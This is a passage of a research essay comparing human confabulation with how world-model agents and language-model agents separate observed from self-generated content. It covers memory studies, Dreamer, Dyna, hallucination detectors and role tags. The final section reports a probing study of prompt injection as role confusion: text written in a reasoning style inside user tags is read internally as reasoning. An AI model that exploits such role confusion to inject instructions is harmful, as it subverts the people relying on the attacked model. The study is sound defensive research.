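The second run resembles a source-memory test, since a person could solve it by working out which run a picture came from. Schnider insists that the filter instead senses whether a memory applies now, which is different from knowing which past episode it belongs to. The psychiatrist really had treated patients. Even if she had remembered this accurately and correctly placed it in her past, she would still have been wrong to leave the therapy session. An AI agent would make a comparable mistake if it took a correctly labelled weather reading from last March for today's weather.

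Schnider bases the distinction on evidence that source tests require deliberate effort, engage a different, upper outer part of the frontal lobes, and don't predict who will act on confabulations. The last point matters most but has the weakest support. To support it, Schnider cites his own unpublished data and a 1997 study by Marcia Johnson and colleagues, which found that a confabulating patient was no worse at judging sources than patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate. One patient can show that poor source memory isn't enough to cause confabulation, but can't rule out that it contributes.

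### An expected event that doesn't happen

Schnider proposes that the brain can sort a memory so early because it reuses an old mechanism for learning that an expectation no longer holds. An animal that has learned to expect food after a signal eventually stops responding if the food stops coming, which psychologists call extinction. Monkeys with damage to area 13 have particular trouble with extinction, and the region contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept expecting her patients even though she went looking for them and never found them.

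To test the idea, Schnider's group asked people with amnesia to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused past and present learned the rule as well as the others, but they were slower to switch faces when the target stopped appearing on the one they had chosen. This difficulty was associated with disorientation, while other cognitive measures were not. In healthy people, the absence of an expected event produces a signal at the front of the head at 200 to 300 milliseconds, even when no reward is at stake.

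Dopamine may be involved, because some dopamine neurons briefly stop firing when an expected reward doesn't come. Extra dopamine should mask that pause. In a very hard version of the picture test, healthy people made more false alarms after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine.

When a picture appears for the first time in the second run, though, no expected event has obviously failed to happen. Schnider shows that the two situations share a brain region, a time window and probably a chemical messenger, but does not yet explain how a signal for "the food didn't come" could indicate "this picture belongs to the earlier run".

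It is also unclear why most people with the typical orbitofrontal injury never develop lasting confusion, or why nearly all of those who develop it eventually recover, some only after many months.

### Rival explanations

Morris Moscovitch and others argue that confabulating patients no longer search their memories strategically or check what comes up, so they accept the first thing that comes to mind. Confabulation sometimes fades as patients regain planning and self-control, but Schnider's patients did no worse on tests of these abilities than non-confabulating patients with similarly severe amnesia. There is some support for a more specific version, in which patients fail to check a memory's content. Asaf Gilboa and colleagues found patients who failed both the picture test and a test of telling very similar items apart. In healthy people, these two tasks produce opposite brain signals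 at the same early moment, so an injury may disrupt two separate checks.

Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, argue that confabulation is a disturbance in a person's awareness of their own past, present and future. For example, a 67-year-old woman explained that her illness began with a sore throat, so she couldn't go to school and her mother called the doctor. Her account is plausible except for her age. In most confabulations, patients mistake a habit or repeated event for a single event, such as what they did yesterday or will do tomorrow. In one experiment, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, but other amnesic patients did not.

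On this theory, the hippocampus gives events their place in personal time. If an injury destroys it on both sides, the patient loses that sense of time and has amnesia without confabulation. If at least part of it survives but receives distorted information from damaged areas elsewhere, the patient confabulates. Dalla Barba and La Corte cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage, and note that researchers have linked confabulation to injuries in more than 20 brain areas. They say that a patient who confabulated after losing the whole hippocampus on both sides, for example, would refute the theory. Schnider maintains that even the most extensive hippocampal damage doesn't prevent confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that in a case he relies on, the inflammation was severe only on the left.

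Critics of Schnider's filter raise three objections. The first is that 200 to 300 milliseconds is too short to verify a memory, such as having had dinner at a restaurant last night. But the filter only has to sort the memory as current or not, without verifying that the dinner took place. A better objection is that the picture test covers minutes, while patients confuse the present with periods of their lives that ended years ago. The link between test scores and disorientation partly answers this, although it doesn't show that the same mechanism works over both timescales. The third objection is that theories of this kind put a little person in the frontal lobe who inspects memories and passes on the true ones. This applies to strategic checking more than to Schnider's filter, since a neuron can fire when food fails to arrive without anything inspecting the memory. The critics' own theory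 doesn't explain how a pattern of activity in the hippocampus comes to represent "yesterday" either.

The third family of theories explains confabulation by patients' motives. Patients may fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment, or remember a more pleasant life than the one they have. But patients don't fill every gap. When asked what they did on 13 March 1985, they tend to say they don't know, as anyone would. Confabulations aren't always pleasant either. Some are bleak, and those that patients act on are often dull, such as having a business meeting to attend.

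Liverani and colleagues tested whether pleasant material gets past the filter more easily. The signal that marks first appearances in the second run was about equally strong for pleasant and neutral pictures. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because the 19 participants were healthy, rarely made mistakes, and saw stock photographs rather than reminders of a life they missed. A wish could also determine what a patient confabulates about once the filter has failed, as Schnider acknowledges.

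### Teaching patients to doubt

If patients who confabulate had lost the check entirely, training should not restore it within weeks. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) tested such training on 20 patients in Granada. All had confabulated for at least three months without improving, and all acted on their confabulations. Those who could walk tried to leave for work, and some who were paralysed on one side tried to get up and do housework.

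Ten patients received nine sessions over three weeks, and the other ten waited. In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a news story or a photograph from their own life, and some items they only had to imagine. They recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each one and who had presented it. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original material again, so that the patient could not dispute the correction. She also told patients it was better not to answer than to guess.

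The researchers measured the results in separate sessions with other material and no feedback:

| Average number | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confabulations** | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| **Correct answers** | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| **No answer** | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| **Wrong source** | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

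Treated patients left no more questions unanswered than before, so they didn't improve by staying silent. Relatives and therapists reported that nine of the ten treated patients had stopped acting on confabulations, while all ten waiting patients still acted on them every day. Five of the waiting patients later received the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.

The effect is large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The researchers first assigned patients to the two groups in turn, and later by where they lived. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the comparison group waited rather than receiving another kind of attention. The researchers also analysed the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only after they had the results. They followed up only three patients at three months, one at nine and one at eighteen.

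The trial can't show whether source errors fell because patients learned to judge where memories came from or because they invented fewer memories. An invented memory has no correct source, so patients who invent less will also make fewer source errors.

Patients' scores for learning and recalling word lists stayed poor, but they added fewer words that weren't on the lists. Triviño and colleagues infer that the later, deliberate checks had survived the injury. Patients didn't use them because they never felt unsure; they accepted one memory immediately, with no others competing. The therapist may have provided an outside signal that an expectation had failed, and did so too consistently for patients to explain it away. Relatives also contradict patients, but they rarely have proof available, and arguing unsystematically sometimes makes matters worse.

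The trial fits poorly with Schnider's account of the lesion site. One patient had bled into the right parietal lobe and another where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, both far from the orbitofrontal cortex. Either an injury elsewhere can disturb the filter indirectly, or people can act on false memories for more than one reason.

### Computer models that misremember

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) presents a model in which recall and imagination use the same mechanism. One network, representing the hippocampus, stores each event after a single exposure. Given random noise, it replays stored events, which train a second network representing the cortex. The second network learns to compress a scene into a few variables, such as the shape and colour of an object, and to rebuild the scene from them. It recalls a scene by working out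 the variables from a fragment and filling in the rest, and it imagines one by starting from variables that didn't come from an event.

The network fills gaps with what is typical. After training on handwritten digits, it recalled each digit as closer to the standard shape. It shrank or enlarged objects shown from an unusual distance. Like people, a version trained on simple stories falsely recalled "sleep" after a list of related words, and did so more often when the list was longer.

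These simulations explain why false memories are plausible, but not why people believe them. None includes a step that checks whether a scene came from a stored event or from freely chosen variables. The model measures how much a scene differs from its reconstruction of that scene, but this indicates how surprising the scene is, not where it came from. An ordinary kitchen would score low whether the model had observed it or generated it. Spens and Burgess also simulate brain damage, but this produces amnesia, not confabulation.

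Their newer model, in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026), uses a language model as the cortex. The hippocampus keeps only the gist of each event and the details that the language model predicted badly, and the language model fills in the rest at recall. The language model is then trained on these reconstructions, including the parts it filled in, so self-generated content enters long-term knowledge in the same way as observed content. Something similar happens when an agent saves its conclusions and later reads them as fresh reports.

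Stocco, Rice and colleagues (2023), in *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory*, come closer to explaining why patients produce the wrong memory. They use ACT-R, a long-established framework for simulating human thought, in which how easily a memory comes to mind depends on its past use and on the current surroundings:

$$A(m) = B(m) + S(m), \qquad B(m) = \log \sum_i (t - t_i)^{-d}$$

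Here $B$ adds up every occasion $t_i$ on which the person formed the memory or used it again, with older occasions counting for less, and $S$ is the boost from the surroundings. The person can also set retrieval cues, which rule out memories that don't fit. Stocco and colleagues suggest that confabulating patients have lost the cues but still get the boost from the surroundings.

As an invented example, suppose the psychiatrist saw patients on 1,000 consecutive days, stopped two years ago, and had one therapy session yesterday. With $d = 0.5$ and time in days, the sum is about 29 for seeing patients and 1 for the session, so the old habit is about 29 times stronger even before counting the effect of the white coats and corridors. The cue "since I came into hospital" would exclude the habit. Without that cue, she would recall the habit instead of the session, which is also the error that Dalla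 Barba and La Corte describe.

However, Stocco and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and did not simulate any patients. They place retrieval cues in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the frontal lobe, outside the region where the lesions Schnider describes overlap. ACT-R as they describe it also doesn't check sources. A memory could include its source as a feature, like a colour, and a cue could then select for it, but something would first have to record the source correctly.

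### What makes a memory a confabulation?

Most medical definitions require a confabulation to be false, but philosophers object that it can be true by luck. A patient who has no access to his biography might make up an age and happen to be right, just as the London agent guessed 12°C on a day when it was 12°C.

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues against defining confabulation by the lack of good reason to believe the memory, because people can lack good reason to believe a genuine memory and have good reason to believe a confabulation. For instance, someone might correctly remember a holiday even after friends have given her strong but misleading reasons to think it never happened. A patient's confabulations can also fit together and stay consistent over time, which is ordinarily a reason to believe a story.

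Bernecker's own definition is based on causal history. A genuine memory depends on how the person originally represented the event, so if that representation had been different, the memory would be too. A confabulation lacks this dependence, so the patient would have given the same age regardless of what he had once known about it.

*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) instead defines confabulation as the product of an unreliable process, whether or not the result is true. Michaelian sees remembering as a kind of imagining aimed at the past, which can succeed without any information from the event itself. He argues that definitions based on what a person has retained have trouble separating a confabulation that happens to be true from a case where someone reads about an event in an old diary and then mistakes this for remembering. Both can be accurate without a trace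 of the original experience. He separates them by whether the content came from inside or outside the person, which is the distinction between self-generated and observed content.

Bernecker and Michaelian disagree about a man who always has coffee at breakfast, has completely forgotten yesterday's breakfast, and seems to remember drinking coffee. Bernecker thinks this can't be a memory of yesterday, because the man would seem to remember coffee even if he had drunk tea. Michaelian thinks it can be, if reconstructing breakfasts this way usually gives the right answer.

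The psychiatrist's case supports Bernecker's definition, at least for anyone who wants to know where content came from. Suppose she had suffered the same injury while still in practice. Asked about the day before, she would have said she had seen patients, and she would nearly always have been right. The same process would have become unreliable on the day she retired, without any change in her brain. On Bernecker's definition, she would have been confabulating all along, because her answer never depended on what had happened the day before.

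## How do agents with world models keep predicted states apart from observed ones?

In an agent with a world model, a programmer can easily look up which calculation produced a state and whether a camera image went into it. Doctors can rarely do the equivalent for a patient, which would be to check whether a memory meets Bernecker's definition.

The Dreamer agents are the best-known example. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The agent's world model is a recurrent state-space model.

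### Two estimates of the same moment

The formulas for perceived and predicted states given earlier describe this design. The distribution behind a predicted state is the prior, and the distribution behind a perceived state is the posterior. When Dreamer trains on a recorded step, it computes both:

1. It updates its summary of the past from the previous summary, state and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
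2. From the summary alone, it computes the prior $p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$.
3. It adds the recorded image $x_t$ and computes the posterior $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$.
4. It draws a state $z_t$ from the posterior and carries it into the next step.

As an invented example, suppose that a robot has just pushed a cup and that its state records only what happened to the cup.

| | Moved left | Didn't move | Fell over |
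|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Posterior if the image shows the cup further left** | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Posterior if the image shows the cup where it was** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The gap between the prior and the posterior is 0.20 if the cup moved as expected and 1.19 if it stayed where it was. Training narrows this gap by moving the prior towards the posterior with a weight of 1, which improves the predictions, and the posterior towards the prior with a weight of 0.1, which makes the states easier to predict.

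The second adjustment is risky because a state that contained no information about the image would be perfectly predictable. Dreamer therefore ignores gaps smaller than 1, so in the example only the cup that stayed put would lead to a correction. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the state, which forces the state to keep the image's content. Even so, training pulls the observed state slightly towards the predicted one.

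This resembles the comparator in the brain, except that Dreamer doesn't subtract the prediction from the input. It uses the gap only for learning.

### A rollout without images

Dreamer uses imagined rollouts to train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Each rollout starts from a posterior state that the model computed from recorded experience, and every later state, up to 16 steps ahead, comes from the prior. During the rollout, the actor picks the actions and the model predicts the rewards.

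If the robot in the example imagines the push, the model might draw "moved left" from the prior. The next update of $h$ then uses the move as if it had happened. The real cup may be glued to the table, but nothing in the rollout could reveal this.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes perception and imagination as two distinct modes of the same model, one with access to the current observation and one without. The program can identify a state's source from the mode it was running, so the state needs no label and has none. Imagined and perceived states consist of the same variables, and the actor and critic accept either without any extra input indicating which it is.

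This works well as long as each state stays where the program put it. If a programmer saved perceived and imagined states in one file without recording the mode, there would be no reliable way to sort them afterwards, and training makes sorting harder by bringing the two distributions closer together. The summary $h$ can also mix the two. If a camera drops a frame and the programmer lets the prior fill the gap, the guess goes into $h$, and every later perceived state depends partly on it.

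In the real environment, Dreamer's actor chooses each action directly from the current perceived state. Dreamer does not plan with imagined future states while it acts, which removes one opportunity to confuse predicted states with observed ones.

### Dreamer 4 and other recent agents

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent model with a tokenizer and a transformer. The tokenizer is a network that compresses each video frame into a compact representation. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next representation from earlier frames and actions, starting with random noise and removing it in four passes. Observed frames come from the tokenizer and imagined ones from the denoising process, so the two are still distinguished by which part of the program produced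 them.

Dreamer 4 attaches a number to each frame to indicate how much noise it contains, not whether it was recorded or generated. When the model generates a sequence, the program adds a little noise to the past frames so that the model is less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. This probably also makes recorded and generated frames harder for the model to distinguish.

The training schedule keeps predicted and observed content apart more strictly. The world model first learns from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Hafner and colleagues then freeze it and train the policy, which chooses the actions, on imagined rollouts that start from recorded clips. The world model therefore doesn't train on imagined frames. In Spens and Burgess's memory model, by contrast, the cortex learns from its own reconstructions.

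The transformer also can't use information about the agent's current task when making predictions. This prevents an error like the one in the prize-or-frog game. Recorded players who were trying to get iron often succeeded, so a model given the task might predict iron whatever the player did. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues use extra clips of successful play to train the policy but not the world model, because the clips could make the world model's predictions too optimistic.

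Dreamer 4 then found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, without having practised in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. Finding diamonds takes experienced players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and a random agent has practically no chance of doing it. So although the success rate for diamonds is low, the agent's training in imagination was evidently useful in the real game.

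The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which now covers Dreamer 4, compares this method with training language models on their own output. The one difference it notes is that a language model is both the policy and the world model. For example, the same network writes the request to a weather tool and can also write the tool's reply, so knowing which network produced a text doesn't tell us whether the text is an action or a predicted observation.

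Other recent agents also start imagining from a state based on real input. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes an agent that computes its starting state from a short recorded sequence and learns to act entirely from the rollouts that follow. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), the critic first trains on real experience while the rest of the agent stays fixed, because predicting a state well doesn't establish how much reward that state will lead to.

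### One value function for real and imagined experience

The critic is where agents most easily lose the distinction. Many agents learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they adjust it by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The rule moves one estimate towards another, since the value of $s'$ is also an estimate. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent applies this rule to both real steps and steps from its world model. The rule doesn't record whether $s'$ was observed or predicted, so $Q$ becomes a single number that mixes real and imagined experience.

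In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) proposed the hallucinated value hypothesis, that an agent learns worse behaviour when it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones. A world model may predict a state that the agent can never reach. Real experience never corrects the value of such a state, so that value depends on the network's initial settings or on how the network generalises from other states.

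Their example is Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. A model that has learned that "west" moves the agent one square to the left may predict that it does so at the border too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma$ is 0.95 and that a square next to the border is 20 moves from the goal, where the agent receives a reward of 1. Heading for the goal is worth $0.95^{19}$, or about 0.38. If the unreachable square still has a starting value of 1, the imagined step into it is worth $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$, so the agent prefers to walk into the border. Bumping into it lowers the estimate for that move a little, but the next imagined step raises it again.

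The researchers tested this on a grid of 42 by 42 squares, with 30 runs per method. Three versions of Dyna that updated real states towards imagined ones soon stopped improving, and their value functions had falsely high values along the border. Versions that never made such updates collected far more reward. The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately put the error into the model and gave unvisited states high values.

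They therefore also tried three standard problems with models that had learned from data. In two of them, the three vulnerable versions did worse than an agent with no world model. In the third, a pole-balancing problem, two of the three did better than that agent.

Their remedy is to imagine backwards. The agent takes a real state $s_t$, asks a second kind of model which state $\hat{s}_{t-1}$ could have come before it, and updates the imagined state towards the real one:

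$$\text{target for } Q(\hat{s}_{t-1}, \hat{a}_{t-1}) = \hat{r} + \gamma \max_a Q(s_t, a)$$

For longer backward sequences, the agent adds up the predicted rewards along the way and still ends at the real state. If the model predicts an impossible state, this then mainly affects that state's value. Some harm can still spread, because a neural network that changes its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for similar states.

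This method did best on all three standard problems when the model was fixed, but part of its advantage may come from its longer sequences, which also spread information about rewards faster. A version that took only one step back had the same protection without this benefit. It did well on two of the problems, but on the third it did worse than the agent without a model.

Dreamer's success is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its critic learns the value of a real starting state from the imagined states that follow, which is the kind of update that Aminmansour and colleagues warn against. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on recorded experience, weighted 0.3 against 1 for rollouts, but even there they use returns from imagination. So such updates aren't always harmful. Dreamer may succeed despite them because its rollouts are short and start from real states, and because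 its world model keeps learning from new experience. The last reason can't be enough on its own, since the vulnerable versions of Dyna often still did badly when their models kept learning.

Later work on Model-Based Policy Optimization, a widely used descendant of Dyna from 2019, suggests that the quality of imagined experience matters more than the fact that it is mixed with real experience. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found that in two simulated robot tasks, agents performed worse after training when their training batches contained more imagined data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the problem to the world model. It learned to predict the next state and the reward together, and because the two were on different scales, it hardly learned the reward. In a task where a simulated human has to stand up, it predicted rewards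 near zero even for successful steps. Most of the critic's training data was imagined, so these predictions outweighed the correct rewards from real steps.

The researchers fixed this by putting the targets on a common scale and having the model predict the next state directly instead of the change from the current one. With both corrections, the method beat the same learning algorithm without a world model in five of seven tasks it had previously failed, while still mixing real and imagined data. Versions that rejected or penalised uncertain predictions had the same problem until the researchers repaired the model, so filtering by uncertainty did not make up for poor predictions.

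An agent can also mix the data without ignoring the source. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, store real and generated experience separately for a robot arm and train the critic with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell] + \rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[w\,\ell],$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one piece of experience, $w$ weights individual generated examples, and $\rho$ limits their total influence. The robot gives generated experience little weight while it is unsure how to act, and more as its behaviour settles. It succeeded in 82% of attempts across five tasks, compared with 56% for a method without generated experience and 64% and 69% for two other methods that used the same world model. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the separate weighting contributed. But the source of each example does affect learning here, which it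 doesn't in Dyna.

### An imagined state can be correct

The robot that imagines pushing the cup may predict the cup's new position exactly, so labeling the state as imagined doesn't help the robot decide whether to rely on it. The robot needs an estimate of how wrong the state is likely to be.

Researchers who work on world models usually call wrong predictions "hallucinations". Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied them with MMBench2, a collection of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. They trained a model with 350 million parameters that largely follows Dreamer 4, and found three types of failure:

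- **Perceptual:** the tokenizer changes the scene before the model has predicted anything.
- **Action-ignoring:** the model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action, so it behaves like a video generator.
- **Scene-diverging:** a rollout contains something physically impossible, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in the game Pong.

They also propose three detectors, none of which needs to know the true outcome. One decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original:

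$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

A prediction unlike anything the tokenizer has learned tends to come back changed from the round trip. The second detector measures how much the prediction still changes in the later denoising passes. The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures how much the results differ. Busy scenes raise all three scores, so Hansen and Wang divide each score by the amount of movement in the scene.

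On 9,000 unseen sequences, higher detector scores went with worse rollouts, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude for each detector. The next table shows how well the detectors identified two kinds of failure across the 200 training tasks. The values are AUROCs, the chance that a case with the failure scores higher than a case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Model ignores actions | Rollout diverges |
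|---|---|---|
| **Decoding and re-encoding** | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| **Instability during denoising** | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| **Disagreement between random seeds** | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| **Movement in the scene alone** | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The last row makes the results for diverging rollouts less impressive. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as diverging if it is no more accurate than repeating the last frame. When little moves, repeating the last frame is already accurate, so movement alone predicts this label almost as well as the detectors do. Dividing by movement gives the detectors the same information and raised the figure for instability from 0.854 to 0.939. The correlation of 0.8 may benefit in the same way, since it also measures quality against a repeated frame. The detectors' advantage is clearer for ignored actions.

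### Using the detectors to choose new experience

Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come from gaps in the training data, since errors were concentrated in situations the model had rarely seen. They therefore used a detector to choose which data to record next. The agent predicted the results of several courses of action, picked the one with the highest decode-and-re-encode score, and carried it out in the simulator.

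They tested this on ten tasks the model had not been trained on. For each source of data, they recorded 50 real trajectories per task and trained the model further. The agent then planned by trying out actions 32 steps ahead in the world model, and replanned every 16 steps.

| Source of the 50 trajectories per task | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| **No new data** | 0.276 |
| **Doing nothing** | 0.163 |
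| **Random actions** | 0.228 |
| **Actions chosen by the detector** | 0.325 |
| **Expert policy** | 0.362 |
| **Human play** | 0.362 |

Choosing data with the detector scored within about 10% of using expert and human data, without needing either. Collecting data through random actions left the agent worse off than collecting no new data, although it greatly improved the model's reconstructions of the new scenes. Hansen and Wang suggest that random behaviour doesn't reliably cover enough situations, and that a task depends mostly on a narrow range of them. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little. All the tasks are simulated, and it is unknown whether the results hold for larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

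### Finding and correcting the wrong part

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct a world model's predictions without new data or changes to the model. The paper defines a hallucinated state as one that the environment couldn't produce from the current state with the chosen action. Such a state may be impossible under any action, such as an agent inside a wall, or possible only with a different action.

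MEND trains a separate network on real transitions only. It adds random noise to the true next state and trains the network to predict, given the current state, which way to move the noisy version to make it plausible again. When given a world model's prediction, the network outputs a similar correction for each patch of the image. Large corrections overall suggest that the prediction is wrong, the patches with the largest corrections show where, and moving the prediction a small step in the direction of the corrections fixes it.

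The researchers tested MEND in two simple navigation environments:

| | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| **Detecting wrong predictions (AUROC, chance 0.50)** | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| **Locating the wrong patches (AUPRC, chance 0.50)** | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| **Reduction in error after one correction** | 6.4% | 3.0% |

AUPRC summarises what share of flagged patches are wrong and what share of wrong patches the method flags. The detection test is less demanding than the definition suggests, because Alrasheed and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. Half of all predictions were therefore "wrong" by design, including many that may have been only slightly inaccurate. A simpler method that compares predictions with the average valid state scored 0.65 and 0.63, so MEND's advantage in PointMaze is modest.

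MEND improved at least 98% of predictions, but only slightly. In a rollout it has to correct every step, because the benefit of a single correction soon disappears. Even then, in Wall, the reduction in error fell from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth.

MEND also can't correct a prediction that the agent went left when it really went right, because both outcomes are plausible and no arrow points from one to the other. The version tested doesn't use the action. Alrasheed and colleagues tried checking whether the action fits the predicted outcome, but this did no better than chance. They think the world model's errors usually still fit the action, because the model used that action to make its prediction.

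MEND also can't serve as a test of source, because an accurate prediction looks like a real next state and should pass.

### When the tokenizer invents part of an observation

A state encoded from an observed image can still contain things that weren't in the image. Hansen and Wang showed their model a maze with a layout that it hadn't seen in training. The tokenizer could put the agent and the goal in the right places but reconstruct the walls of a maze from the training data. The model hadn't predicted anything yet, so the program would correctly label this state as encoded from a camera image. But the walls came from what the tokenizer had learned earlier. Any rollout from this state would start with the wrong walls, and a planner could send the agent through a gap that doesn't exist.

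In this case, the agent would need a separate label for each part of the scene rather than one for the whole state, because its position is observed but the walls are self-generated. MEND's map of suspicious patches has roughly the right form, but MEND looks for errors in predictions and treats the current state as correct.

An agent can at least detect this error immediately by comparing its reconstruction with the image it already has, whereas it can check a prediction only when the next image arrives. On a common measure of image quality, the tokenizer's reconstructions scored about 38 decibels for familiar tasks and 17 for new ones. Broader training largely solves the problem. A publicly available tokenizer trained on far more video scored nearly 37 on the new tasks, and Hansen and Wang's tokenizer reached 38 after further training on them. Until its tokenizer has had such training, the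 agent could keep the original image along with the encoded state to check whether a wall was there.

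## Does a language model identify a speaker by the label or by the style?

The harness of a language-model agent, like the program that runs a world model, can identify the source of each piece of content. It passes this information to the model through role tags in the context, which are usually built from reserved tokens that only the harness can insert. The tags mean nothing to a model before training, so it has to learn from examples what, say, a tool tag implies about the text that follows.

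Suppose the London agent has a working weather tool, which returns 4°C. Its context is then a single sequence made up of these parts, each with markers that show where it begins and which role it has:

| Part of the context | Role tag | Who produced it | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing instructions and a description of the tool** | System | Developer | 0 |
| **The question about the weather in London** | User | User | 0 |
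| **A thought that the answer requires the tool** | Reasoning | Model | 1 |
| **A request to run the tool for London** | Assistant | Model | 2 |
| **"4°C"** | Tool | Weather service | 0 |
| **A sentence telling the user that it is 4°C** | Assistant | Model | 1 |

### Training on the model's own words

The weights in the last column follow *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training system for agents that use tools. During training, a model reads a recorded conversation and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training then reduces the loss

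$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, q),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to token $y_i$, $q$ is the user's query and $w_i$ is the weight. Requests to tools count double because a malformed request does more harm than an imprecise sentence.

Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.5 to a word in its thought, 0.8 to a word in its request and 0.01 to the "4" from the weather service. These contribute 0.69, 0.45 and 0 to the loss. If the "4" had a weight of 1, it would contribute 4.61, more than the other two together. Training would then mostly push the model to write London's temperature itself.

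Setting these weights to zero is called masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that masking the user's words teaches a model to answer questions instead of predicting them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, masks the query results so that the model learns how to inspect a database rather than what a particular one contains. The results stay in the context because the model needs them for its next step.

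*Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask while training a small model to use several tools, and the model's reward quickly collapsed. This contrasts with earlier findings for single tools, perhaps because results from several tools make training less stable.

The mask labels each token's source for the training program, but it is not part of the model's input. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to know whether each token came from the model or the world, and warns that a masking bug can silently ruin a training run. Even a correct mask doesn't directly teach a model to tell speakers apart. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts its own next words, so the model can use any method of identifying the speaker that leads to the right words.

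Masking every tool result during training also removes the useful factual signal that, in Ortega and colleagues' scheme, teaches an agent to predict its observations. The model may still learn from the reward when a guess turns out badly.

### Probes that learn only the tag

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examines what models learn about speakers. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from these numbers, in this case the role of the text.

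Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training such a probe because text in reasoning tags nearly always sounds like reasoning. The researchers instead put each of 250 passages of web text inside system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The words were identical in every version, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed the hidden states. The researchers also added filler text so that the probe couldn't identify a passage's role from its position.

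They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each token, a probe gives every role a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100%. The table shows the average probability of the role that the text originally had:

| | Reasoning | Assistant's answers | User's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct tags** | 85% | 96% | 74% |
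| **No tags** | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| **User tags around everything** | 85% | 92% | 82% |

The reasoning was inside user tags, so it should have scored near 100% as user text, but it scored 2%. The probes had learned only from tags, yet they responded to style, so a reasoning style must change the hidden states in much the same way as a reasoning tag does.

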